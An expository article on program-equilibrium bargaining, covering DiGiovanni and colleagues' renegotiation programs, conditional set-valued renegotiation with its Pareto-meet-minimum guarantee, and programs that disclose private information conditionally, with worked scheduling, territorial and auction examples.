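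### The renegotiation program

DiGiovanni and colleagues respond to these limits with a program that each player can submit alone and that can contain almost any other program. The player starts with the program they would otherwise have submitted, called the default program, and adds a renegotiation function. This function maps each outcome to one that is at least as good for both players, and better for someone in at least one case.

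```
RenegotiationProgram(opponent):
1   if opponent is also a renegotiation program:
2       outcome = result of my default against opponent's default
3       if my function and opponent's function give the same new outcome:
4           return my action in the new outcome
5       else:
6           return my action in the old outcome
7   else:
8       return my_default(opponent)
```

Suppose the defaults in the Scheduling Game are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", and both functions turn every mismatch into a meeting in Slot 3. Each program then runs as follows:

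- Line 1 checks whether the opponent's text follows the same template. The default and the function inside it may be different.
- Line 2 works out what the two defaults would do against each other. Player 1's would choose Slot 1 and Player 2's would choose Slot 2.
- Line 3 applies both functions to this mismatch. Both give Slot 3 for both players.
- Line 4 returns Slot 3. The players meet, and each gets 1 instead of 0.

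If the functions had returned different results, the program would have reached line 6 and chosen Slot 1, as its default does. If the opponent does not renegotiate, line 8 runs the default.

In line 2, the program tests the defaults against each other, ignoring the code around them. This matters when a default compares texts. The flexible program gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1", so it gives way if it reads Player 1's default alone, but not if it reads the whole renegotiation program.

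Proposition 1 in the paper states that adding the same renegotiation function to both players' programs is an SPI. The proof follows directly from the code. Both programs pass the tests in lines 1 and 3, so the players get the outcome that the function assigns, which is at least as good for both as the default outcome. The table shows this for four pairs of defaults:

| Player 1's default | Player 2's default | Without renegotiation | With renegotiation |
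|---|---|---|---|
| Always Slot 1 | Always Slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Always Slot 1 | Flexible | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Flexible | Always Slot 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Flexible | Flexible | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This SPI, unlike the one for the Demand Game, requires no assumptions about how delegates think. It works for any pair of defaults, provided that all the programs halt and can reliably recognise one another's template.

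### Why a player would use it

Proposition 1 compares a world where both players renegotiate with a world where neither does. Each player chooses alone, however, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also need to show that renegotiating is a good choice for an individual. Proposition 2 does this for players who are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. The assumption has two parts, both about programs that fail to renegotiate with each other:

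1. The opponent's program treats a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default inside it.
2. A default that the player would actually use treats an opponent's renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default inside that program.

Suppose Player 1 adds a renegotiation function to a program that was already the best choice given Player 1's beliefs. The opponent could be one of three kinds.

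If Player 2's program does not renegotiate, Player 1's program runs its default in line 8. By part 1 of the assumption, Player 2's program reacts as it would to the default alone, so the outcome does not change.

If Player 2's program renegotiates but the two functions disagree, both programs fall back to line 6 and play the defaults against each other. By part 2, Player 1's original program would have produced the same outcome.

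If the functions agree, Player 1 gets the improved outcome, which is at least as good as the original one.

Adding the function therefore never lowers Player 1's payoff against any opponent that Player 1 considers possible, so it cannot lower the average payoff either, whatever probabilities Player 1 assigns to these opponents. This proves only that renegotiating is no worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that a player who is otherwise indifferent will choose to renegotiate, because it creates more opportunities to coordinate.

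### Would anyone punish renegotiation?

DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the assumption by questioning what a player would gain from punishing a renegotiation program. If renegotiation fails, the program acts as its default would have, so they find it implausible that a player would respond to it differently than to the default.

A program can also punish by accident. The flexible program from the scheduling example does so if it compares texts literally. It gives way to "always Slot 1", but a renegotiation program with "always Slot 1" as its default has a different text, so the flexible program chooses Slot 2 and Player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. An extra space stops two CliqueBots from cooperating for the same reason. The flexible program avoids this problem if it is itself the default of a renegotiation program, because line 2 then gives it the text "always Slot 1".

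Such accidents can outweigh the gains from renegotiation. Let *s* be the probability that Player 2's program would give way to the plain text but not to the renegotiation program, and let *t* be the probability that it insists on Slot 2 but will renegotiate to Slot 3. By renegotiating, Player 1 loses 3 points with probability *s* and gains 1 point with probability *t*, so renegotiating is worthwhile only if *t* is more than 3*s*. In the original example, Player 1 insisted on Slot 1 because the probability of meeting the flexible program was above 1/3. If that program compares texts literally, *s* is also above 1/3, so *t* would have to be above 1, which is impossible. With the same beliefs that led to the failed meeting, Player 1 would therefore refuse to renegotiate.

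Opponents might also have reason to treat renegotiators differently. DiGiovanni, crediting James Faville and Lukas Finnveden, notes that agents may avoid basing their demands on fine details of each other's code, for fear of being exploited. They might instead rely on a crude signal, such as whether the other side uses SPIs. An agent that does not renegotiate could then make tougher demands of one that does.

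### Softer conflict, tougher demands

Even if nobody punishes renegotiation, the prospect of it may change the default programs that players choose. In the Scheduling Game without renegotiation, insisting on one's own slot is worthwhile only if the other player gives way with a probability *r* above 1/3. If both players will turn any mismatch into a meeting in Slot 3, insisting earns

3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*,

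while giving way still earns 1. Insisting is now better for any *r* above 0. Two players who would have met in Slot 1, for payoffs of 3 and 1, may both insist and end up in Slot 3 with 1 each. This does not contradict Proposition 1, which takes the defaults as given. But Player 1 loses two points compared with a world in which renegotiation was impossible.

DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He distinguishes two conditions that an agent might have to meet before others agree to an SPI with it. Under participation independence, the agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

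Program games satisfy participation independence automatically, because the players submit their programs without seeing each other's choices and a renegotiation program keeps the demands of its default. DiGiovanni illustrates this with two agents negotiating over the values of a successor system. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both propose to fight for control without the device.

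Foreknowledge independence can still fail. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its opponent renegotiates, but only because it expected renegotiation when it wrote its program. Had it known that the opponent would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. The players who start insisting in the Scheduling Game do the same thing. Oesterheld raises a similar worry about someone who will put an AI system in charge of their resources in twenty years. He argues that it would be a problem if knowing that they will use surrogate goals changed many of their decisions in the meantime, such as how to train their AI systems. DiGiovanni also points to a related objection by Vojtech Kovarik, who considers the usual framing of SPIs unrealistic. Whether agents should insist on foreknowledge independence is an open question on DiGiovanni's agenda.

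The order of moves may also matter. A player who submits first could reveal private information through their willingness to renegotiate, such as how much they fear a conflict, and may also try to influence the other's program. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not need simultaneous submission, but says this needs more careful checking. If the order does matter, a player who waits too long could lose the chance to renegotiate on acceptable terms.

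Finally, two players who both want to renegotiate may choose incompatible functions. Player 1's function could turn every mismatch into a meeting in Slot 1, while Player 2's turns it into a meeting in Slot 2. Both functions meet the definition, because payoffs of 3 and 1, or 1 and 3, are better for both players than 0. But the programs find different outcomes in line 3 and fall back on their defaults, so the players still fail to meet.

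## Conditional set-valued renegotiation: a guaranteed minimum payoff

The two players in the last example both want to repair their missed meeting, but one proposes Slot 1 and the other Slot 2, so they have the same disagreement as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. A game can allow many safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and players who have to agree on one face a new bargaining problem. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's paper, gives the example of two countries that would both prefer a lottery to a war. One might accept only a lottery that reflects its chances of winning the war, and the other only one with even odds.

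Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggest that a player could accept any improvement the other player demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In the Scheduling Game, such a player always gets at least 1, because even the other player's favourite slot gives it 1. But if the other player reads the program, they can demand that slot every time, so the player gives up any chance of getting 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues want to guarantee the player at least 1 without giving up this chance.

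### Sets instead of single outcomes

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable replacements for the default outcome, rather than just one. If the two sets overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap.

Because the replacements can include lotteries over the slots, the possible payoffs in the Scheduling Game fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0) for no meeting, (3, 1) for Slot 1 and (1, 3) for Slot 2. The efficient outcomes lie on the edge between the two favourite slots, where the payoffs add up to 4. Slot 3, at (1, 1), is inside the triangle.

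Suppose the default programs have failed to coordinate. Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will probably accept only Slot 2 among the efficient outcomes, but might also accept Slot 1. Player 1 can submit the set of all outcomes worth at most 1 to Player 2, which includes Slot 1, Slot 3 and all lotteries between them. If Player 2 is demanding and accepts only outcomes worth at most 1 to Player 1, the best outcome in the overlap is Slot 3, and each player gets 1. If Player 2 also accepts Slot 1, that becomes the outcome and Player 1 gets 3. With a single replacement, Player 1 would have had to either insist on Slot 1, and get 0 against the demanding opponent, or settle for Slot 3 from the start.

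An overlap may contain several outcomes that are efficient within it, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap is better for one player without being worse for the other. Both programs share a selection function that picks one of these outcomes.

### Why the set must depend on the opponent

Adding an outcome to a set can help against one opponent and hurt against another. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this with a diagram of the Scheduling Game, and the numbers below are another example.

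Suppose Player 1's set contains every outcome worth at most 0.8 to Player 2. The best of these for Player 1 is an 80% chance of meeting in Slot 1 and otherwise no meeting, for payoffs of 2.4 and 0.8. (A certain meeting in Slot 1 would be better for both, but a general guarantee has to work for whatever set a player starts with.) Player 1 considers adding Slot 3:

| Player 2 accepts | Original set | Slot 3 always added | Slot 3 added only against the first opponent |
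|---|---|---|---|
| Only Slots 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Anything | 2.4, 0.8 | 2.4, 0.8 or 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.8 |

Against the opponent who accepts anything, the overlap now contains both the lottery and Slot 3. Player 1 prefers the lottery and Player 2 prefers Slot 3, so the selection function may pick either. If it picks Slot 3, Player 1 loses 1.4 points by adding it. Player 1 avoids this loss by adding Slot 3 only where needed, which requires a set that depends on the other player's program.

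### The program

DiGiovanni and colleagues call the resulting method conditional set-valued renegotiation, or CSR. Their Algorithm 2 looks like this:

```
CSRProgram(opponent):
1   if opponent is also a CSR program:
2       outcome = result of my default against opponent's default
3       my_set = my_function(opponent's function, outcome)
4       their_set = opponent's function(my_function, outcome)
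5       overlap = outcomes that are in both sets
6       if overlap is not empty:
7           outcome = select(overlap)
8       return my action in outcome
9   else:
10      return my_default(opponent)
```

Lines 3 to 7 are the new part. If the defaults lead to a missed meeting, each player's function receives that outcome and the other player's function, and returns a set of outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the missed meeting. If Slot 3 is the only outcome in both sets, line 7 selects it and the players meet in that slot. If the sets share no outcome, the default result stands.

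A player who does not want to renegotiate can give their program a function that always returns the empty set, so the program always ends up with the default result.

### The lowest efficient payoff

The guarantee concerns a payoff profile called the Pareto meet minimum (PMM). It gives each player the least that they receive in any efficient outcome:

*u*ᵢᴾᴹᴹ = the minimum of *u*ᵢ(*a*) over all efficient outcomes *a*.

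In the Scheduling Game, the worst efficient outcome is Slot 2 for Player 1 and Slot 1 for Player 2. Each player gets 1 in their worst case, so the PMM is (1, 1), the same payoffs as in Slot 3.

To reach the PMM, each player adds certain outcomes to their set. Player *i*'s Pareto meet projection of an outcome *a* contains every outcome that meets two conditions, where *j* is the other player:

- Player *i* gets at least the larger of *u*ᵢ(*a*) and *u*ᵢᴾᴹᴹ.
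- Player *j* gets exactly the larger of *u*ⱼ(*a*) and *u*ⱼᴾᴹᴹ.

In other words, Player *i* offers to raise the other player to the PMM payoff if necessary, but no higher, and accepts any improvement for themselves. The projections of some outcomes in the Scheduling Game are line segments:

| Outcome | Player 1's projection | Player 2's projection | Shared point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | From 1, 1 to 3, 1 | From 1, 1 to 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
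| 2.4, 0.8 | From 2.4, 1 to 3, 1 | From 2.4, 1 to 2.4, 1.6 | 2.4, 1 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | From 1.5, 1.5 to 2.5, 1.5 | From 1.5, 1.5 to 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 3, 1 | Only 3, 1 | Only 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

After a missed meeting, Player 1's projection consists of Slot 3, Slot 1 and the lotteries between them. The third row shows that the projections don't help players who are already above the PMM but still at an inefficient outcome.

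### Theorem 3 and its assumptions

A player starts with the CSR program they would otherwise have submitted and extends it. For each opponent, the extended program works out what the original program would have achieved and adds the player's projection of that outcome to the set. According to Theorem 3, a player never expects to do worse by extending, and if both players extend, each gets at least their PMM payoff. The result needs these assumptions:

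- **Continuous actions.** Every projection must contain at least one outcome that the players can actually produce. If Slot 3 did not exist, no pair of slots would pay 1, 1. A lottery could still do so, by choosing Slot 1 and Slot 2 with probability 1/4 each and no meeting otherwise.
- **A transitive selection function.** If every outcome added to the overlap is at least as good for both players as the previous selection, the new selection must also be at least as good for both.
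- **No punishment of CSR.** As in Proposition 2, programs that do not renegotiate treat a CSR program like the default inside it.
- **No punishment of the extension.** Each player is certain that the other's function will respond to the extension either by leaving its set unchanged or by adding outcomes from the same projection. It will not remove anything.
- **Ties go to larger sets.** If two programs have the same expected payoff, the player submits the one that accepts more outcomes.

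The players must also choose their programs independently. According to the paper's summary, this assumption could fail if two players think alike and each takes their own choice as evidence of the other's. The theorem applies to such players only if they consider this evidence negligible or ignore it.

Selecting the outcome with the highest total payoff is a transitive rule, provided it breaks ties consistently. A rule that is not transitive might select (1.5, 2) from one overlap, then switch to (2, 1.5) after the players add (1.6, 2). Player 2 would lose half a point from an addition meant to help both players, so it would have a reason not to add the outcome.

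### Why extending is safe

Take any program that Player 1 thinks Player 2 might submit, and let *x* be the outcome of Player 1's original program against it. Player 1 now adds the projection of *x*. There are three possibilities:

1. Player 2's set contains nothing from the projection. The overlap stays the same, and the outcome is still *x*.
2. Player 2's set contains part of the projection, and the two sets already overlapped. Everything new in the overlap is at least as good for both players as *x*, so a transitive selection function picks an outcome that is too.
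3. Player 2's set contains part of the projection, but the sets did not overlap before. The new outcome comes from the projection, so it is at least as good for both players as *x*.

Player 1 does no worse in any of these cases, so Player 1's expected payoff cannot fall. The same reasoning applies to Player 2. If both players extended and one still ended up below the PMM payoff, each set would contain its owner's projection of that result. The two projections share a point worth at least the PMM payoff to both players, so the programs would have found a better outcome, which contradicts the assumption.

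For example, suppose both players insist on their own slot and originally refuse all renegotiation, so the original outcome is (0, 0). Player 1 adds the segment from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and Player 2 adds the segment from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The only point in both sets is (1, 1), so the players meet in Slot 3 without either needing to know what the other would propose.

A more generous addition would not be safe in the same way. Suppose Player 1 also offered a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player. A Player 2 who would have accepted Slot 1 now has a reason to remove it and hold out for the coin toss. Player 1 would then get 2 instead of 3, and so could no longer be certain that the addition would go unpunished.

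The argument above also shows that Player 1 loses nothing by adding only Slot 1. If both players added only their favourite slots, their sets would not overlap and they would miss the meeting. The assumption about how players break ties rules this out. The assumption is unnecessary for a player who thinks the opponent might accept Slot 3 but not Slot 1, because adding Slot 3 then raises that player's expected payoff.

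### Repeating the procedure

If one round of renegotiation gets the players to 1, 1, more rounds may not take them the rest of the way. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that renegotiate for a fixed number of rounds, with each result serving as the default for the next round. Their Proposition 5 shows that the players may still finish arbitrarily close to the PMM, even if every round makes both of them better off. The result applies to games that have a continuous range of payoffs, are not zero-sum, and do not allow two players to both get their best payoff.

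The problem is that each player may expect the other to make most of the concessions. Suppose the Scheduling Game has ten rounds, and Player 1 believes that Player 2 will offer a little more each time and, by the last round, accept outcomes worth up to 2.9 to Player 1. Player 1 then only needs to raise the payoff it allows Player 2 by 0.01 per round, from 1 to 1.1. If Player 1 is right, they finish at (2.9, 1.1), which is efficient, and Player 1 would gain nothing by offering more.

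If Player 2 has the same belief about Player 1, both players raise their offers by only 0.01 per round. They finish with 1.1 each, a total of 2.2 out of a possible 4. Both beliefs are wrong, but subjective equilibrium allows that. The beliefs also satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3, because neither player expects the other to punish an extension.

### A floor that is sometimes too low to help

At (1, 1) the players get 2 points in total, half the total at any efficient outcome. The theorem therefore limits how much they lose when bargaining fails, but it doesn't ensure that they reach an agreement. It guarantees each player only what they would get by accepting the other's most extreme efficient demand.

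The value of this guarantee depends on the game. The paper's summary describes two countries dividing a territory worth 100 units, where each would lose 50 in a war. An efficient agreement could give everything to either side, so the PMM is 0 for both. The guarantee saves each country from losing 50, but both could still gain nothing from the territory. The summary also mentions mutually assured destruction. The guarantee rules out annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than face it.

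In other games, the PMM is worse for both players than the outcome they want to escape. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, lone cooperation is efficient because the defector gets 4, the highest payoff in the game. The cooperator gets 0, so the PMM is 0, 0, while mutual defection gives each player 1. In the Demand Game, the outcome is efficient when an army faces an unarmed country, which gets −5. The PMM is therefore −5, −5, and a war that gives each country −3 is still above it. The PMM is this low because its definition counts every efficient outcome, including those that a player could easily avoid.

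### Rabin's guarantee for players who talk

DiGiovanni and colleagues take the idea of the PMM from research on communication before a game. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-game Communication*, studies two players who know each other's payoffs and can talk before they choose their actions. He asks whether talking leads them to a Nash equilibrium, and whether that equilibrium is efficient. He rejects the strong version of both claims but proves that if the players do reach an equilibrium, and they talk for long enough, each gets at least the payoff of their worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium.

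In the Scheduling Game, this minimum is again 1 for each player. In the Demand Game, Rabin's minimum is 0, much better than −5. It excludes the outcomes in which an unarmed country gets −5, because they are not equilibria: the country could do better by raising an army.

Rabin's result assumes that the players know each other's strategies, apart from any randomisation. DiGiovanni and colleagues report that he also considered players who may be wrong about each other, and that the guarantee then fails. They allow for such mistakes too, but recover a guarantee by giving the players binding, readable programs and by restricting what the players believe about punishment.

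The summary also compares the theorem with a bargaining procedure that Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 for agents with different ideas of fairness. That procedure secures the PMM if every agent uses it, but Yudkowsky did not prove that each agent would individually choose to use it.

### Exploiting the fallback

The restriction on beliefs about punishment may be the weakest part of the argument, because CSR can encourage tougher demands just as basic renegotiation can. If Player 1 would originally have accepted only Slot 1, Player 2 would lose a point by refusing it. Once Player 1 extends the program, refusing Slot 1 leads to Slot 3, where Player 2 loses nothing but Player 1 gets 1 instead of 3.

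Theorem 3 does not rule this out, because it compares Player 1's programs while holding beliefs about Player 2 fixed.

DiGiovanni, who wrote the paper with Clifton and Macé, accepts in his research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk that Algorithm 2 needs reworking. The algorithm offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. He suggests offering it only to opponents that do not bargain harder against programs that use SPIs. An opponent that bargained harder would then lose the fallback that made it safe to do so. Reworking the algorithm is still one of the agenda's research goals.

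### Agreeing on the selection function

Algorithm 2 assumes that both programs use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the choice of function doesn't affect what the players can achieve, because they can adjust their sets to compensate. If so, choosing a function doesn't bring back the bargaining problem, even though each player would prefer one that favours them.

Suppose both sets contain Slots 1 and 2. A function that favours Player 1 selects Slot 1, and one that favours Player 2 selects Slot 2. If the players switch to the second function, they can still get Slot 1 by removing Slot 2 from their sets. When the overlap contains only one outcome, every function must select it, so any outcome that is possible under one function is possible under every other. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that players have no reason to expect a better deal from one function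 than from another. An arbitrarily chosen player could propose a function, and the others would have no reason to refuse.

This shows only that the players could compensate for an unfavourable function. Player 1 might suspect that Player 2 would bargain just as hard under a function that already favours Player 2. The players must also still settle on the same function. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to choosing a common programming language, where nobody minds which language they use as long as everyone uses the same one. Players who have had no contact could still choose different functions. One program might then select Slot 1 and the other Slot 2 from the same overlap, and they would fail to coordinate. This cannot happen when the overlap has only one efficient point, as it does when two stubborn players both extend their programs and meet at 1, 1.

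### Recognising a renegotiator

Like the basic renegotiation program, a CSR program has to recognise its own template in the opponent's code. An opponent that renegotiates equivalently but has a different structure would fail the test in line 1. Both sides would then run their defaults, and the guarantee would not apply.

Besides reading the template, an extended program has to work out what its opponent would have accepted from the original program, even though that situation never arises. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists this ability to verify counterfactual behaviour as an assumption to relax. One possibility is to give an AI system a surrogate goal and delegate the whole negotiation to it, so that the other side only has to verify the change of goal. The agenda leaves open whether this would work.

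The programs also need both players' payoffs to calculate the PMM, or even to identify which outcomes would be an improvement for both sides. In a real negotiation, each side may know much more about its own losses from conflict than about the other's. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to such cases by using programs that reveal private information only on certain conditions.

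## Programs that disclose private information on conditions

The programs described so far are for games in which both players know the whole payoff table. When a player has private information, such as the strength of its army or the lowest price it would accept, readable code is not enough, because it shows what the program will do but does not prove facts about the program's owner. A line stating that the owner is strong is no evidence, since a weak player can write the same line. If the code contains the true facts, the opponent can read them without giving anything in return.

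In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose programs that disclose private information only to opponents whose programs do the same and follow an agreed policy. They describe their work as the first study of program equilibrium under private information.

### A deal that fails

The main example, adapted from the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, is a dispute over territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 10. Country 1 proposes a split, and Country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. Country 1 believes there is a 25% chance that the army is strong.

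War is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to a weak Country 2 and 70 − 10 = 60 to a strong one, so these are the lowest offers that each would accept. If Country 1 offers 60, there is always peace and Country 1 keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 against a weak opponent but has to fight a strong one, which is worth 20. On average it gets

(3/4) × 80 + (1/4) × 20 = 65.

Country 1 therefore offers 20, and a strong Country 2 goes to war. The payoffs from war are 20 and 60, although a split of 30 and 70 would have given each side 10 more. Country 2 cannot get this split by announcing that it is strong, because a weak Country 2 would make the same announcement.

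Private information on both sides causes similar failures in trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, voluntary bargaining without an outside subsidy generally cannot ensure that every worthwhile sale takes place.

### Why a strong country might refuse inspection

Suppose Country 2 can admit inspectors who verify its strength. If the inspectors learned nothing else, a strong Country 2 would lose nothing by admitting them, and Country 1 would conclude that Country 2 was weak if it refused. With many levels of strength, the strongest types disclose first, the next strongest then disclose to avoid being mistaken for weaker ones, and so on, in a process economists call unraveling.

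In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, however, the inspectors also learn which of two places is the weak point in Country 2's defences. Say that a sneak attack on the right place gains Country 1 5 points and costs Country 2 15, while an attack on the wrong place costs Country 1 10. Without inspection, an attack loses Country 1 2.5 points on average, so it does not try. After an inspection it knows where to strike, and nothing stops it from doing so. For a strong Country 2, the possible outcomes are:

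| | What happens | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | Offer of 20, then war | 20 | 60 |
| **Unconditional disclosure** | Offer of 60, then a sneak attack | 45 | 45 |
| **Conditional disclosure** | Offer of 70, no attack | 30 | 70 |

A strong Country 2 prefers war to unconditional disclosure, so unraveling does not occur. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), suggests that AI systems could face the same difficulty. If a system can prove a fact about itself only by sharing all the parameters of its neural network, it may also expose its weaknesses.

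### The disclosure device

DiGiovanni and Clifton add disclosure to the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues. The game has this order:

1. Chance determines each player's type, which is everything the player privately knows. All players know the probabilities, but each learns only their own type.
2. The players submit their devices simultaneously.
3. Each device responds to the other devices by disclosing its owner's type, or not, to each of the other players.
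4. Each device chooses an action. It can use the types that others have disclosed to its owner and a random signal that all players share.

The equilibrium device is a relative of CliqueBot:

```
device(other devices, signal):
    for each other player j:
        if j's device is the agreed one:
            disclose my type to j
    if all devices are the agreed ones:
        return my part of the agreed policy
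    else:
        return my part of the punishment
```

In the territorial dispute, the agreed policy could be that Country 1 offers 70 to a strong Country 2 and 20 to a weak one, and never attacks the weak point. Country 1 then gets 67.5 on average instead of 65. A strong Country 2 gets 70 instead of 60, and a weak one still gets 20. If Country 2 submits a different device, Country 1's device offers nothing, and Country 2 can get no more than its war payoff.

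If Country 1 submits a different device, Country 2's device discloses nothing and rejects every offer. Country 1 then expects (3/4) × 60 + (1/4) × 20 = 50 from the war. If Country 2 had already disclosed its type, Country 1 could also have attacked the weak point, which would have raised its expected payoff to 55. Withholding the information therefore makes the punishment more severe. In games with more than two players, the other players still disclose their types to one another, so they can coordinate a punishment without informing the player they are punishing.

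### The folk theorem

The theorem concerns payoffs that satisfy two conditions:

- They are feasible, meaning that some joint policy produces them on average. The policy can depend on everyone's true types and on the shared signal.
- They are interim individually rational. For each player, the others have a punishment that leaves every type of that player with no more than the agreement gives it. The punishment can depend on the punishers' types, but not on the type of the player they punish. "Interim" means that players judge their payoffs knowing their own type but not the others'.

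DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a commitment game with these devices has an equilibrium for every payoff profile that satisfies both conditions, and no equilibria with other payoffs. These are Bayesian Nash equilibria, in which every type of every player does as well as possible on average, given the probabilities of the other players' types. If everyone submits the agreed device, the players learn each other's types and can carry out the policy. A player who submits anything else faces the punishment without knowing the others' types, and by the second condition gains nothing.

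The theorem matters mainly because it shows that ex post efficient outcomes, meaning those that are efficient given the players' actual types, are possible. In the example, any peaceful split without a sneak attack is ex post efficient, while war is not. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that their theorem includes all efficient payoffs, but payoffs must still meet the second condition. Giving Country 2 the whole territory would be efficient, but Country 1 would get 0 and would rather fight for an expected 50.

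### What disclosure adds

Under complete information, feasible payoffs can be supported in equilibrium as long as they give each player at least the minimax payoff. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Françoise Forges also requires incentive compatibility, because her commitment devices cannot disclose players' types and rely on what players report.

No efficient agreement in the example satisfies this extra condition. Country 2 would always report the type that receives more land, so a peaceful agreement would have to give both types the same share. That share would have to be above 50 to satisfy a strong Country 2, which would leave Country 1 with less than the 50 it expects from war. With verified disclosure, the share can depend on Country 2's actual strength, and a weak Country 2 cannot claim the larger share.

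The contracts that Peters and Szentes study can also disclose types, but they do so unconditionally. A player who is about to be punished can therefore learn the other players' types first and use that information against them. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that, as a result, these contracts support fewer payoffs than Forges's devices.

The 2022 version also applies conditional disclosure to an auction in which both sides have private information. Two firms bid for a good, the higher bid wins, and both firms pay what they bid. Each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation *s*, and each bids *s*²/2, for an average payoff of 1/6. If both bid nothing and a coin toss decides the winner, each firm's average payoff is 1/4. With conditional disclosure, the firm that values the good more can win it with a tiny bid while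 the other bids nothing, which raises the average to almost 1/3. This agreement is not incentive compatible, because the firm with the lower valuation would like to overstate it.

Partial disclosure is sometimes enough. If Country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it would not need to make disclosure conditional. But partial disclosure is not enough in an example from the 2022 version, where a village's warriors camp on a mountain, with stronger warriors at higher altitudes. Villages with weak warriors stay silent because an attacker who does not know the camp's location lands troops farther from the village. These villages end up fighting, even in some cases where both sides would prefer a settlement.

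### A program that simulates disclosure

The device in the theorem cooperates only with the exact devices in the agreed profile, so it is as fragile as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's simulation technique in a program called εGroundedFairSIRBot, where SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". Other programs can ask it whether it will disclose and what action it will take. For two players, it works roughly like this:

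```
SIRBot(opponent, question):
    if question is "Will you disclose?":
        with probability ε: return Yes
        if opponent discloses and acts as agreed: return Yes
        return No
    if question is "What will you do?":
        if opponent does not disclose: return punishment
        with probability ε: return agreed action
        if opponent acts as agreed: return agreed action
        return punishment
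```

Each program checks its opponent by simulating it, and the simulated program may start further simulations. All programs at the same depth of simulation share one random number. When the numbers at two successive depths are both below ε, the programs there disclose their private information and act as agreed without further checks. Every program above them detects this and does the same, so copies always carry out the agreement.

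At ε = 0.1, it takes about 110 levels on average to reach two such numbers in a row, and with two players the number of simulations roughly doubles at each level. The program halts with probability 1, but running it this way would be infeasible. Storing and reusing simulation results, as Cooper and colleagues do in their later programs, might help.

The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount δ by switching programs. If *ū* is the highest payoff that any player can get in the game, then

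δ = *ū* × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1).

This is about 23% of the highest payoff at ε = 0.1 and 2% at ε = 0.01. The equilibrium is only approximate because a program that discloses its owner's type but then breaks the agreement can escape punishment if either of the first two random numbers is below ε. A smaller ε reduces this risk but makes the simulations deeper, averaging about 10,100 levels at ε = 0.01. The program also cuts some simulations short to make sure it halts, so it occasionally punishes an opponent that would have cooperated.

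### Keeping a secret in readable code

The theorem assumes that a device can hide its owner's type until the other devices meet its conditions. A program that publishes all its code may reveal the type immediately. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the strategy code from the private data and publishing only the strategy code. Alternatively, AI agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box to inspect each other. The copies would report only what the agents' devices had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

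*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar arrangement for selling inventions. An investor will not pay for an idea without seeing it, but could use it for free after seeing it. The inventor and the investor therefore send AI agents to negotiate in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that outsiders cannot look into. If the agents agree, the system releases the invention and the payment. Otherwise it deletes everything. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 50 without it. Without this protection, the inventor keeps the invention secret and gets 50, while the investor gets nothing. In the model, secure negotiation gives the inventor 75 and the investor 25.

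Secure hardware can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several providers. If three providers must collude to steal it, and each adds an independent 50% chance of detection, theft is unprofitable as long as the secret is worth at most 21 times the penalty each would face. An inventor whose secret is worth more than that would disclose only part of it.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a statement without revealing anything else, could instead disclose selected facts. Stephenson and colleagues object that buyers may not know which facts to ask about. Someone who wants a forklift could receive proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds and buy it without learning that it is an elephant. Even the fact that something is possible can be worth hiding, as it was for the Manhattan Project. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) uses cryptography to hide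 the rules themselves. A designer commits to a mechanism without revealing it, and the players can detect whether she later departs from it.

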